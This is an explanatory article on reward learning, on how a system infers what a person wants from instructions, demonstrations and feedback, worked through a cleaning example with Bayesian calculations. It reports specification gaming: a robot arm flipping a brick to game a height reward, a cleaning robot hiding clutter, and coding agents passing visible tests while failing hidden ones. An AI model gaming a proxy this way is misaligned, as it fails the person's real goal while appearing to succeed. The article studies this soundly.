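# Learning what a person wants from instructions, demonstrations and feedback

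## Why a request leaves the task open

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can infer what a person wants from what the person says, does and approves of, when nobody has fully specified the goal. Even a request as plain as "clean the apartment" requires this kind of inference. One cleaner mops the floors, wipes behind the stove and empties the closet. Another clears the tables, pushes the crumbs under the sofa and shuts everything else in the closet. A visitor would call both apartments clean. Whether the second cleaner has done the job depends on who asked. Someone expecting guests in an hour may be happy with the result, but someone with a dust allergy will not be.

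So the request fits at least two guesses about what the person wants. On the *thorough hypothesis*, the person wants the apartment clean everywhere, including where nobody looks. On the *presentable hypothesis*, the person wants the apartment to look clean and does not mind hidden dirt. The second cleaner's result, with tidy surfaces and hidden dirt, is a *cover-up*, which succeeds under the presentable hypothesis but fails under the thorough one.

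The *intended task* is what the person wants done, whether or not they said it or could say it fully. The *literal specification* is the task as the words, score or test define it. The cover-up arguably meets it, since in everyday speech a "clean" room can be one that only looks tidy. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the intended task, such as how tidy a room looks. Problems arise when a cleaner, human or mechanical, follows the specification or the proxy in a case where it differs from the intended task.

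### What people leave unsaid

People leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. A host expecting guests and someone with allergies use the same three words to ask for a clean home. The host doesn't mention that only its appearance matters tonight, and the person with allergies doesn't mention that it has to actually be clean, because each thinks this is obvious.

People are especially likely to leave prohibitions out of a request. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, pointed out that the list of things not to do is much longer than the list of things to do, and that people forget it because their surroundings already satisfy it. When letters are lying safely on the desk, nobody thinks to add "and don't throw out the letters". Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made the same point in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. If a robot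 earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase that stands in the way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but would then need others for damaging the electrical sockets and the walls. The designer meant something closer to moving the box "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

Experiments with AI agents, meaning language models that carry out multi-step jobs with software tools, show how much can depend on what a request leaves unsaid. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote full instructions for 48 computer tasks, then made versions with parts blurred or missing. Given the full instructions, the agents finished the job in 77.0% of runs and kept to its constraints in 98.7%. With the constraints unstated, they finished in 77.5% of runs, so checking only for finished work would have revealed no problem.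 But they kept to the constraints in only 4.7% of runs, and no run did both.

That is a harsh test, since it holds agents to rules that nobody told them, and a careful human might have missed some of those rules too. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) ran a fairer test, in which an agent could discover the unstated constraints by exploring its surroundings. The best of 16 models from early 2026 passed 48.3% of the 205 scenarios, and later models may well do better. A better listener can guess more of what the speaker left out, but the request still fits both kinds of clean.

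### A measure that covers part of the task

Many systems learn from numbers instead of sentences, and numbers can also leave out part of what a person wants. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *reward function* assigns each outcome a number for how much the person values it. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. The programmer's formula is a proxy, an attempt to write down the person's real reward function. Anything the programmer meant but left out of the formula has no effect on training.

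*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) describes a well-known case. The researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The obvious reward is one point for a finished stack and nothing otherwise. With that reward alone the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce a stack, so it never received the reward. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for reaching the brick and for lifting it. Height seemed a safe sign of lifting, since a brick should be well above the table only if the gripper is holding it.

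*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which a robot arm was meant to stack a red brick on a blue one. In one version, the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm was not touching the brick. Placing the red brick on the blue one would have raised that face, but turning it upside down also did so and was much easier, so the arm flipped the brick. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller specification would also have required the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. No one asking for a stack of bricks would think to mention either condition.

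Popov and colleagues did eventually get their stack, with trained policies that succeeded in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. But there are two reasons not to dismiss the flipped brick as an ordinary bug that engineers find and fix. First, the researchers caught it because an upside-down brick is easy to see on video, but they could miss a good cover-up. Second, Krakovna and colleagues argued that a stronger learning algorithm can find intricate loopholes that a weaker one would miss, so a small error in the reward can matter more as algorithms improve.

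*SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a written description of a program and a set of visible tests, but withheld other tests that used the same features in combination, as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests. They passed fewer of the hidden tests, and the gap between the two pass rates grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the code. Some of that gap may be honest failure at a harder job rather than gaming, and the pass rates alone cannot show how much. Either way, as the programs grew, passing the visible tests became a less reliable sign that an agent had done the intended task.

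Designers use proxies because the true goal is impractical to measure, not because they are careless. Amodei and colleagues suggested that the true goal for a cleaning robot might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can supply that judgement for every training run, so the designer uses a question that is easier to check, like "is there any visible dirt on the floor?" The answer is a fair guide to most cleaners' work, but a robot that covers up the dirt would also pass. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which the designer wants the house clean with everything in its place, but the reward counts visible clutter, so the robot may end up hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets.

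### Behaviour that fits more than one goal

If people cannot write the reward function down correctly, a machine may be able to infer it from what they do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed this in 1998, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The method is called inverse because it infers a reward function from good behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a given reward function to find good behaviour.

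The evidence can be a *demonstration*, which is a record of the person doing the task, or *feedback*, which covers the person's ratings of results, choices between them, and corrections. Recovering a reward function, rather than just copying the person's movements, is attractive because the function carries over to new places. A recording of someone cleaning one apartment is of little use in another with a different floor plan, but knowing that the person cares about the inside of the closets is useful in both.

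Ng and Russell encountered a problem they called degeneracy, in which a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal. For example, a reward function that gives every outcome the same number makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstration. Less artificial cases are common. A person who spends the evening tidying the living room may want the whole apartment clean and have started there, or may care only about the room where guests sit. More footage of the same evening will not show which is true. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell's 1998 work with observing that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward function. Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick, among the functions that fit, one that separates the observed behaviour as much as possible from the alternatives. This gives the computer a definite answer, but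 it is a tie-breaking rule that the researchers chose, and it adds no evidence about what the person wants.

The right demonstrations can sometimes show which of two equally plausible interpretations is correct. A January 2020 article in Quanta Magazine described a two-armed robot in Scott Niekum's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin that watched a person set a table by putting a fork to the left of a plate. The robot could not tell from this whether forks belong to the left of plates or on that particular spot on the table, but it could after a few demonstrations.

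### Weighing one goal against another

The arithmetic behind the fork is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 7 to 5 on a horse mean a 7-in-12 chance of winning. For two hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E, the rule reads:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The left side gives the odds of A against B after seeing the evidence. The first bracket gives the odds beforehand, and the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is under A than under B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) notes that this form works for any two hypotheses, whether or not they exhaust the possibilities. This is useful here because a person may want something other than a thorough job or a presentable apartment. Since both hypotheses may be wrong, high odds for one over the other do not make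 it true.

To use the rule, a learner needs to know how probable a person's action is under each goal. If people always did the best thing for their goal, a single slip would rule the true goal out for good. Researchers therefore usually assume *Boltzmann-rational choice*, a model in which people choose better options more often, but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, built a general account of reward learning on it. In its simplest form, the probability that a person picks option c is

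P(c) = exp(β × value of c) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person becomes almost certain to pick the best option. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) still uses this model and traces it to work Luce published in 1959.

In the fork example, suppose a fork in the place the person wants is worth 2, a fork anywhere else is worth 0, and β is 1. With two places to choose from, the person picks the wanted one with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88, and the other with probability 0.12. Suppose also that the robot starts with even odds between "left of the plate" and "that spot on the table".

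- The plate stands where it always stands. The place to its left *is* the usual spot, so both hypotheses give the person's action a probability of 0.88. The likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even, and a hundred repetitions would leave them even.
- Someone moves the plate, and the person puts the fork to the left of it again. This has probability 0.88 under one hypothesis and 0.12 under the other. The likelihood ratio is e², about 7.4, and "left of the plate" rises to 88%.
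- The same thing happens with the plate in yet another place. The ratios multiply to about 55, and the probability reaches 98%.

How fast the robot learns depends on how reliable it assumes the person is. If β were 0.5, the first move of the plate would give odds of only 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 73%. If β were 0, the robot would learn nothing, however often the plate moved. The same steps apply to the apartment once each outcome there has a value under each hypothesis.

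Jeon and colleagues showed that much human behaviour can be modelled this way if it is treated as a choice from a set of options. Someone comparing two results picks from two, someone demonstrating a task picks from all the ways they could have done it, and someone giving an instruction picks from the things they could have said. Even switching a robot off is a choice, because the person could have let it carry on. In most of these cases nobody sees the list of options, so the learner has to assume one, and a wrong list can lead to a wrong conclusion. If the fork would not have fitted in its usual spot after the plate moved, then placing it beside the plate is much weaker evidence of what the person wants. The formula also treats mistakes as noise that shrinks as more is at stake, but real people also make the same serious mistake repeatedly.

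### Immediate aims and lifelong values

"What a person wants" can be understood narrowly or broadly. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ends of a range. At the narrow end, a system learns the aims a person is pursuing at the moment, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. At the ambitious end, it learns the person's preferences over the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing them after the person has died.

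Christiano thought the ambitious project was very hard, and that it was unclear how to do it even in principle, with unlimited computing power. People give inconsistent answers to simple questions about how to balance their own welfare against that of others, and there may be no single answer that they want. The narrow project looks more tractable. The usual objection is that it won't be enough, because sufficiently clever machines will make long-term plans far better than human ones, and helping people with everyday tasks gives no guidance about which of those plans to carry out. Christiano replied that people's present aims include understanding their own values better and staying in effective control of the machines they use, so a system that learned those aims properly would help with the larger question too. Christiano also granted that the relationship between the two projects is not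 well understood.

The subject here is what a person wants from a particular task. To clean an apartment properly, a machine does not need to understand what its owner wants from life, but it does need to find out whether the owner cares what is in the closet.

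## Stating the competing hypotheses so that they can be told apart

"The person wants a clean apartment" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify how pleased the person would be if the cleaner only hid the mess. A hypothesis about a goal becomes testable once it assigns a number to every result the cleaner might produce. In the table below, the value is how much the person likes the finished apartment, and the net value is that number minus a penalty for the time the job takes.

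| Result | Value if thorough | Value if presentable | Time cost | Net if thorough | Net if presentable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough clean | 10 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Cover-up | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Nothing done | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean underneath, untidy on view | 6 | 0 | not used | not used | not used |

A cover-up scores 2 under the thorough hypothesis because a person who minds hidden dirt still places some value on tidy surfaces. No cleaner would aim for the fourth result, with spotless floors under the furniture and clutter on every table. It is included only for use in questions, so it has no time penalty. The two hypotheses start out equally likely.

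The numbers are invented. In the Boltzmann model, only the differences between values affect what a person chooses, so adding 5 to every value in a column would change nothing. Doubling every value and halving β, the person's assumed reliability, also gives exactly the same predicted choices, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. They therefore fixed the overall size of the values before comparing hypotheses. The table does something similar by giving the best result a value of 10 under both hypotheses. The calculations below use β = 1 unless stated otherwise.

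### Cases where the hypotheses disagree

Evidence can separate two hypotheses only if they predict different choices or judgements in the situation where the evidence arises. Since only differences in value count, a simple way to look for such a situation is to take pairs of finished results and work out how strongly the person would prefer one to the other under each hypothesis.

| Choice between two finished results | Preference for the first, if thorough | Preference for the first, if presentable |
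| --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough clean, or nothing done | 10 | 10 |
| Cover-up, or nothing done | 2 | 10 |
| Thorough clean, or cover-up | 8 | 0 |
| Clean underneath but untidy, or cover-up | 4 | −10 |

Preferring a thorough clean to an untouched mess doesn't help tell the hypotheses apart, because both predict it equally. Preferring a cover-up to the mess is weak evidence, because its probability is 88% under one hypothesis and nearly 100% under the other. The third choice, between the thorough clean and the cover-up, is more useful. A person who wants a thorough job will almost always pick the thorough clean, while a person who wants a presentable apartment could pick either, so picking the thorough clean doubles the odds of the thorough hypothesis. In the last row, the two hypotheses predict opposite choices.

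The last two choices are useful because they vary the dirt that nobody sees. The presentable hypothesis predicts that someone who finds crumbs under the sofa will leave them, while the thorough hypothesis predicts that they will sweep them up. Much everyday evidence fits both hypotheses because nobody lifts the sofa on an ordinary evening. Moving the plate in the fork example also changed the one thing on which the hypotheses differed.

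Sometimes comparing results can't distinguish two hypotheses about what a person wants. Someone may want clean floors for their health or out of pride. If every result has the same value under both motives, the cleaner doesn't need to know which one the person has, at least for this job.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, retell a parable about an army that trained a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did very well, but researchers then noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and that the network had learned to measure brightness. More photographs of the same kind would have fitted "tank type" and "brightness" equally well, but a single photograph of an American tank in sunshine would have shown which one the network had learned.

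KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning uses this. The learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible, answers only when they all agree, and otherwise asks a person. A cleaner built this way would wipe the kitchen table without asking but would ask about the sofa. Taylor and colleagues note that, under certain conditions, such a learner asks only a limited number of questions and makes no critical errors. One condition is that the learner's list of hypotheses includes a correct one.

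### Where the hypotheses come from

Traditionally, the hypotheses come from a designer, who lists the features a person might care about. Bobu and colleagues gave a robot arm three features for carrying a cup from a shelf to a table: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. Each hypothesis was a set of weights on those features. The apartment needs only two features, visible dirt and hidden dirt, and the hypotheses differ in whether hidden dirt has any weight. A designer can also write templates for rules instead of features. MIT News' *Showing robots how to do your chores* describes a robot that used templates for conditions such as "this must eventually happen" to learn to set a table. After 30 human demonstrations, the robot had spread its belief over 25 candidate rules, each encoding a slightly different preference. In simulation, it made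 six mistakes in 20,000 attempts.

Lists like these work well for cups and cutlery, where a designer can foresee most of what matters. In a home, people care about too many things for anyone to list, so researchers have turned to language models, which have learned a lot about what people usually want. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) gave a language model a few demonstrations of a task, along with records of the robot doing the same task in a default way, such as by the shortest path, and asked the model what goal would explain the difference. If a person carrying coffee takes a detour to avoid a laptop, a good answer is "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics", which also applies to carrying a glass of water near a phone. When the robot later met new objects, the language model identified which ones played the same role as the objects in the demonstrations, and the robot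 reused the reward function it had already learned.

The researchers tested this on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, measuring how often the reward function picked whichever of two motions the person would prefer. *GIFT* beat the next best method by 7% on the two simpler tasks, carrying a mug and sweeping around a spill, and by 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer. After a demonstration of a paintbrush going into a backpack, a competing method that compared words treated a toothbrush as similar, and one that compared appearances selected a dish scrubber. Both missed the modelling clay, which belongs with the paintbrush if the goal is to pack art supplies.

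But packing a paintbrush also fits the goal "set aside painting supplies", in which case the clay should stay behind. *GIFT* commits to one description, and Amin and colleagues list as limits that it neither calibrates its confidence nor abstains when unsure. The language model may also describe the goal too broadly or too narrowly. A learner needs both descriptions to notice that the clay is the object to ask about.

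Other systems consider several possible goals at once. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model generates a person's possible food preferences, predicts where the person would go under each one, and revises its estimate of what they prefer when they start moving. The test cases varied which restaurants were open, which matters because going to the only open restaurant is poor evidence of what someone prefers.

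Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, extend the *assistance game*, a model in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows at first. Standard versions assume a fixed list of possible goals, but in their *open-universe assistance game*, goals can be added or removed as the person talks. For example, someone may begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to a vanilla cake for twelve, and then rule out dairy.

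The GOOD system uses language models to propose sets of goals, drop those the conversation no longer supports, and compare the rest in pairs, as in a tournament. It then acts on the sets with the best records. In tests on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding, at least one version of GOOD in each area matched or beat systems that worked directly from the conversation, though it cost somewhat more to run. Language models did most of the scoring, so small differences between systems may not mean much. A more dependable advantage is that a person can read the list of goals and notice what is missing.

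A robot can include the right hypothesis in its list and still not know which one is right. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot built to help a cook who has given only a vague preference, such as something sweet and healthy. A language model proposes dishes that fit the cook's words and actions. In 967 simulated trials, the right dish was among the robot's top three guesses 98.1% of the time but ranked first only 57.5% of the time. Giving the robot the complete list of 30 recipes raised the first-place rate only to 62.5%. Letting it ask about two questions per meal raised that rate to between 75% and 79%, even without the list. The difficulty was mostly that the same actions fit more than one dish. For example, a cook who fetches oats and fruit could be making oatmeal or a parfait,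 and the robot can tell which by asking whether the dish should be warm or chilled.

People seem to guess at goals in a similar way. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) asked participants to guess the word someone was spelling with lettered blocks. A model that proposed words from familiar patterns and then checked them against the person's moves predicted participants' guesses better than an exact calculation over hundreds of words. It was about as accurate as the exact calculation at identifying the word, with far less computation. It also made similar mistakes to people when the early blocks were misleading. A cleaner who sees wine glasses on the counter may likewise think of guests first and take a while to think of other explanations.

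### A goal that is missing from the list

Suppose the person has a dust allergy and the cleaner has only a dry broom. The person wants the dust gone, but stirring it up while they are at home is worse than doing nothing. Neither hypothesis accounts for this. Both give the thorough clean a net value of 7 and doing nothing a value of 0, so a learner that asks only when its hypotheses disagree would start sweeping without asking.

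If the cleaner begins a cover-up by brushing crumbs towards the sofa and the person stops it, the person has chosen to have the cleaner do nothing rather than cover up the mess.

- Under the thorough hypothesis the cover-up has a net value of 1, so the probability of stopping it is 1 / (1 + e¹), or about 0.27.
- Under the presentable hypothesis it has a net value of 9, so the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁹), or about 0.00012.

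The likelihood ratio is about 2,180, which raises belief in the thorough hypothesis from 50% to 99.95%. The cleaner therefore starts on the thorough clean, which raises even more dust, and the person stops that too. Both hypotheses give this second interruption the same probability, 1 / (1 + e⁷), or about one in 1,100, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and belief stays at 99.95%. The cleaner is now almost certain of a hypothesis that has just predicted the person's behavior badly. Bayes' rule divides belief only among the listed hypotheses, so when all of them are wrong, the least wrong one ends up with nearly all of it.

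The warning sign is that the evidence was improbable under every hypothesis. A learner that tracks only the odds between hypotheses will miss this, because the small probabilities cancel. Bobu and colleagues enabled the robot to detect it by estimating β along with the goal, instead of fixing β in advance. With β at 1, the thorough hypothesis gives the two interruptions a joint probability of about 0.00025. With β at 0, where the person chooses at random, the probability is 0.25, about a thousand times higher. When the best estimate of β is close to zero for every goal on the list, the robot should conclude that it doesn't understand the person, and stop and ask.

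In their cup-carrying task, a simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, but distance from the body was not one of the robot's three features. The robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the possible weights, with β at its lowest values. When a real person imperfectly demonstrated keeping the cup close to the table, the robot found the right weights with a moderately high β. In this small example, the method could distinguish between an unfamiliar goal and a slightly clumsy demonstration.

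Robots that ignore the problem can learn things nobody meant to teach them. In another example, a person pushed on the arm to keep a cup upright, but the robot's only feature was the cup's distance from the table. With β fixed, the robot treated the pushes as evidence about that distance, and its path began to oscillate. When β was estimated, its beliefs changed little. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, 2018) had already reported that learning more cautiously from such pushes reduced this unintended learning in a study with people and a real robot arm.

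Poor fit is a less reliable sign that the true goal is missing when the list of hypotheses is long. Bobu and colleagues warn that a rich set of hypotheses may explain each piece of evidence fairly well even without the true goal, so the misfit can be mistaken for ordinary noise. They suggest gathering more evidence, of more varied kinds, until no single hypothesis can explain all of it. For example, a person who stops the broom every time but never objects to a damp cloth is unlikely to be choosing at random.

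### Leaving room for "none of these"

Another safeguard is to include "none of these" as a hypothesis. Since it doesn't specify what the person wants, it gives no reason to expect one choice over another. For example, it might assign a probability of one half to each side of any two-way choice and start with 2% of the belief, leaving 49% for each of the other two hypotheses.

| Belief | Thorough | Presentable | None of these |
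| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| After the person stops the cover-up | 92.9% | 0.04% | 7.1% |
| After the person stops the thorough clean | 2.3% | under 0.01% | 97.7% |

The second interruption, which left the original odds unchanged, now clearly shows that something is wrong. If the thorough hypothesis had been right, adding "none of these" would have done little harm, because its odds against the thorough hypothesis would have halved each time the person did something that the thorough hypothesis predicted with near certainty.

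*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), first presented at a workshop in 2024, describes an early version of GOOD that had such an entry. A language model plays a person with each goal in turn, then a person with no stated goal, and the system checks how probable the user's actual words would be in each case. If the goals on the list are cocoa and noodles and the user asks for something refreshing, the person with no stated goal fits best, so the system proposes new goals. On a multiple-choice test with 20 candidate answers, adding the entry lowered accuracy slightly, from 94.4% to 93.2%. However, human judges did not find the whole system significantly better than a version that planned directly from the conversation.

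Proposing the right goal can be much harder than recognising it. The later version of GOOD ranked a correct answer first on all 30 questions of a similar test when the candidates were guaranteed to include one. When a language model had to generate the candidates, without that guarantee, the same ranking method scored 33.3%. The right answer may have been missing from the candidates or ranked too low, but the other methods in the test did about equally badly.

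Once somebody thinks of the allergy, the learner has to assign it a probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, proposed taking a new hypothesis's probability from "none of these" and leaving the ratios among the old hypotheses unchanged. The cleaner would split the 97.7% on "none of these" between the allergy and the explanations it still hasn't thought of.

*On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) points out that a learner under this scheme loses the usual guarantee that its beliefs will eventually match the truth, because it can keep adding false hypotheses that fit the past too well. An allergy, a headache and a sleeping baby would all explain the two interruptions perfectly, since somebody thought them up for that purpose. The learner can fix this by giving a new hypothesis no credit for events that happened before anyone proposed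 it, and judging it only on how well it predicts what comes next. If the allergy is the reason, the person should welcome a damp cloth but still object to a quiet broom, whereas if the baby is the reason, the quiet broom should be fine.

### Choosing the prior

Leaving a goal off the list amounts to giving it a prior probability of zero, and because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, no evidence can raise it. The priors of the goals on the list matter most when the evidence is weak. Suppose guests are due in an hour, so the presentable hypothesis starts out nine times as probable as the thorough one. Each time the person picks a thorough clean over a cover-up, the odds of the thorough hypothesis double, so it takes four such choices to make it the favourite, at 16 to 9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2,180 would easily outweigh the same prior.

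Bobu and colleagues gave every hypothesis the same prior because they had no information to favour any of them, and the apartment example does the same. Whether equal priors are neutral depends on how the possibilities are divided. If the hypotheses are "clean everywhere", "tidy for guests" and "tidy for the landlord", equal priors give two thirds of the belief to wanting a presentable apartment. A language model can cause this tilt by accident if it words one goal in several ways. A sensible precaution is to group goals that match in the value they give to every result, then divide belief among the groups.

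The prior should reflect any information about what people in similar situations usually want. For example, most people who ask for a quick clean before a party probably care mainly about how the place looks. How bad a mistake would be shouldn't affect the prior. If the learner treats a dust allergy as more probable than it is because sweeping would make the person ill, its beliefs no longer match the evidence. The harm should be counted in the allergy hypothesis's values, where it can affect the choice of action without changing the probability the learner gives the allergy.

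## Reading the instruction and what it leaves out

A request is usually the first evidence a learner gets about a goal. The literal meaning of "clean the apartment" fits both hypotheses equally well, so it leaves the odds even. But the person chose those words over others for a listener who already knows something about parents, landlords and closets.

In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of what speakers leave out. As Xu, Yang and colleagues put it in *Inferring the Unspoken* (2026), people say only what the listener can't fill in. A listener can therefore learn from what is missing. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives this example and describes how recent models of pragmatics, the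 study of meaning in context, handle it. These models start with an imaginary listener who takes words literally, then add a speaker who chooses words with that listener in mind. The real listener works backwards from the words to what such a speaker probably wanted.

The reason given for a request can by itself shift the odds between the two hypotheses. For "clean, my parents arrive in an hour", we assume the same 9-to-1 odds in favour of the presentable hypothesis as when guests were due in an hour. For "clean, I am moving out", we assume 9-to-1 odds in favour of the thorough hypothesis, because people handing back their keys often face an inspection.

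The person could also have said more. Suppose they could add "everywhere, even inside the closet", add "only what shows", or add nothing. The cleaner would follow either addition exactly, but the extra words cost the speaker 1 point of effort. A speaker who adds nothing expects the cleaner to go by the reason. With parents on the way, that means a cover-up nine times in ten and a thorough clean otherwise. Using the net values from the apartment table, the three options are worth the following to someone whose parents are coming:

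- If the person wants a thorough job, adding nothing is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6, "everywhere" is worth 7 − 1 = 6, and "only what shows" is worth 1 − 1 = 0. The Boltzmann model gives a 1.2% chance of adding nothing.
- If the person wants a presentable apartment, the same options are worth 8.8, 6 and 8. The chance of adding nothing is 66%.

The same steps for the person moving out, whose cleaner would do a thorough job nine times in ten, give the second column.

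| | "My parents arrive in an hour" | "I am moving out" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in the thorough hypothesis, from the reason alone | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of adding nothing, if thorough | 1.2% | 60% |
| Chance of adding nothing, if presentable | 66% | 28% |
| Belief in the thorough hypothesis, counting the silence | 0.2% | 95% |

Silence is much stronger evidence in the first case. Someone who wants the hidden dirt gone loses 6 points if the cleaner guesses wrong, so they have good reason to speak up. Someone who only wants the place to look tidy loses 2 points if the cleaner does too much, and may not bother to say so.

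The 0.2% figure depends heavily on what the speaker expected. Suppose the speaker has a dust allergy and assumes that any cleaner will do the inside of the closet, regardless of the parents. They would add nothing to the instruction 60% of the time, so their silence would be almost no evidence. Belief in the thorough hypothesis should then stay at about 9%, which is about 45 times higher than 0.2%.

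### Wishes that seem bound to come true

People also leave out things they want because they can't imagine the job being done any other way. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2026), give the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know that the city has a metro, and expects to cross the river and walk through the centre, which they would like to see. They don't think to ask for a route through the centre, so the guide sends them by metro and they reach the museum without seeing it.

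Tulli and colleagues call a place or situation a bottleneck if every route to the goal passes through it. Users have no reason to mention something they think is a bottleneck, but a machine with other means may be able to avoid it. For example, an apartment owner who keeps the vacuum cleaner at the back of the closet may assume that nobody can clean without emptying the closet first, but a cleaner who brings their own vacuum doesn't need to.

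Their method considers the pictures of the world that the user might have, finds the bottlenecks in each, and treats all of them as things the user might want. The robot then looks for a plan that includes them all, and asks the user only if it can't find one. In simulated mazes of 64 squares, it asked 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for a robot that asked about every candidate. In a layout of four connected rooms, both robots asked 3.2 questions.

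In a study with 54 people, 68.5% said they would buy the robot that asked one targeted question over the one that asked about everything. The latter asked 22 questions in the tourist scenario, so some of that preference may just be impatience. The method also relies on users recognising and truthfully reporting an unstated wish when the robot names it. That assumption seems reasonable for a river crossing, but less so for a standard of cleanliness the person has never put into words.

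### Reading too much into a choice

The silence calculation assumed that the speaker was thinking about how the cleaner would interpret the words. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when a robot wrongly makes that assumption. In their terms, a *literal* person does what is best for their goal, while a *pedagogic* person picks the action that best shows the goal to a watching robot. A literal robot assumes that it is watching a literal person, and a pedagogic robot assumes that it is watching a pedagogic one.

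They illustrate this with a robot trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to take either, whereas a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. In an idealised version, the person makes no mistakes, the robot starts from even odds, and it sees the person take the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is literal becomes 67% sure that grass is forbidden, because the person was certain to take the pavement if grass is forbidden and had a one-half chance of taking it otherwise. A robot that assumes the person is pedagogic becomes completely sure, because a teacher would have taken the grass if it were allowed. If grass is in fact allowed and the person merely happened to take the pavement without meaning to teach, this second robot is certain of something false.

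Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in any game where the person and robot share the same payoff. Write U(person, robot) for that payoff:

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The first step holds because the pedagogic robot is, by definition, the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot, and so does at least as well with it as a literal person would. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. A robot that misjudges the person therefore does at least as well by wrongly assuming they are literal as by wrongly assuming they are pedagogic.

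The human data came from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. They moved through a grid to a goal, crossing tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them points. One group only had to score well. The other group knew that someone would learn from watching them, and earned a bonus based on how well the learner did. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse when watching people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did when watching people who were teaching.

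The literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. The theory also predicts that the pedagogic robot should do best with these people. One reason it didn't is that only 70% of those asked to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. But when the researchers simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by only about ten percentage points, to 90%, and was still higher than the literal robot's, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

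A better model of people did not fix this. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can predict behaviour more accurately overall and still be worse for inferring goals. Inferring a goal from an action depends on how much the action's probability under the model differs between goals. A model can predict most actions correctly and still give the informative ones the same probability under each goal.

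This result comes from moves on a grid, and people may be more consistently cooperative when they talk. Still, it is a reason to give less weight to what a person leaves unsaid. If the cleaner halved β when interpreting what the person left unsaid about their parents' visit, its belief in the thorough hypothesis would fall to 2% instead of 0.2%.

### An objective written for other situations

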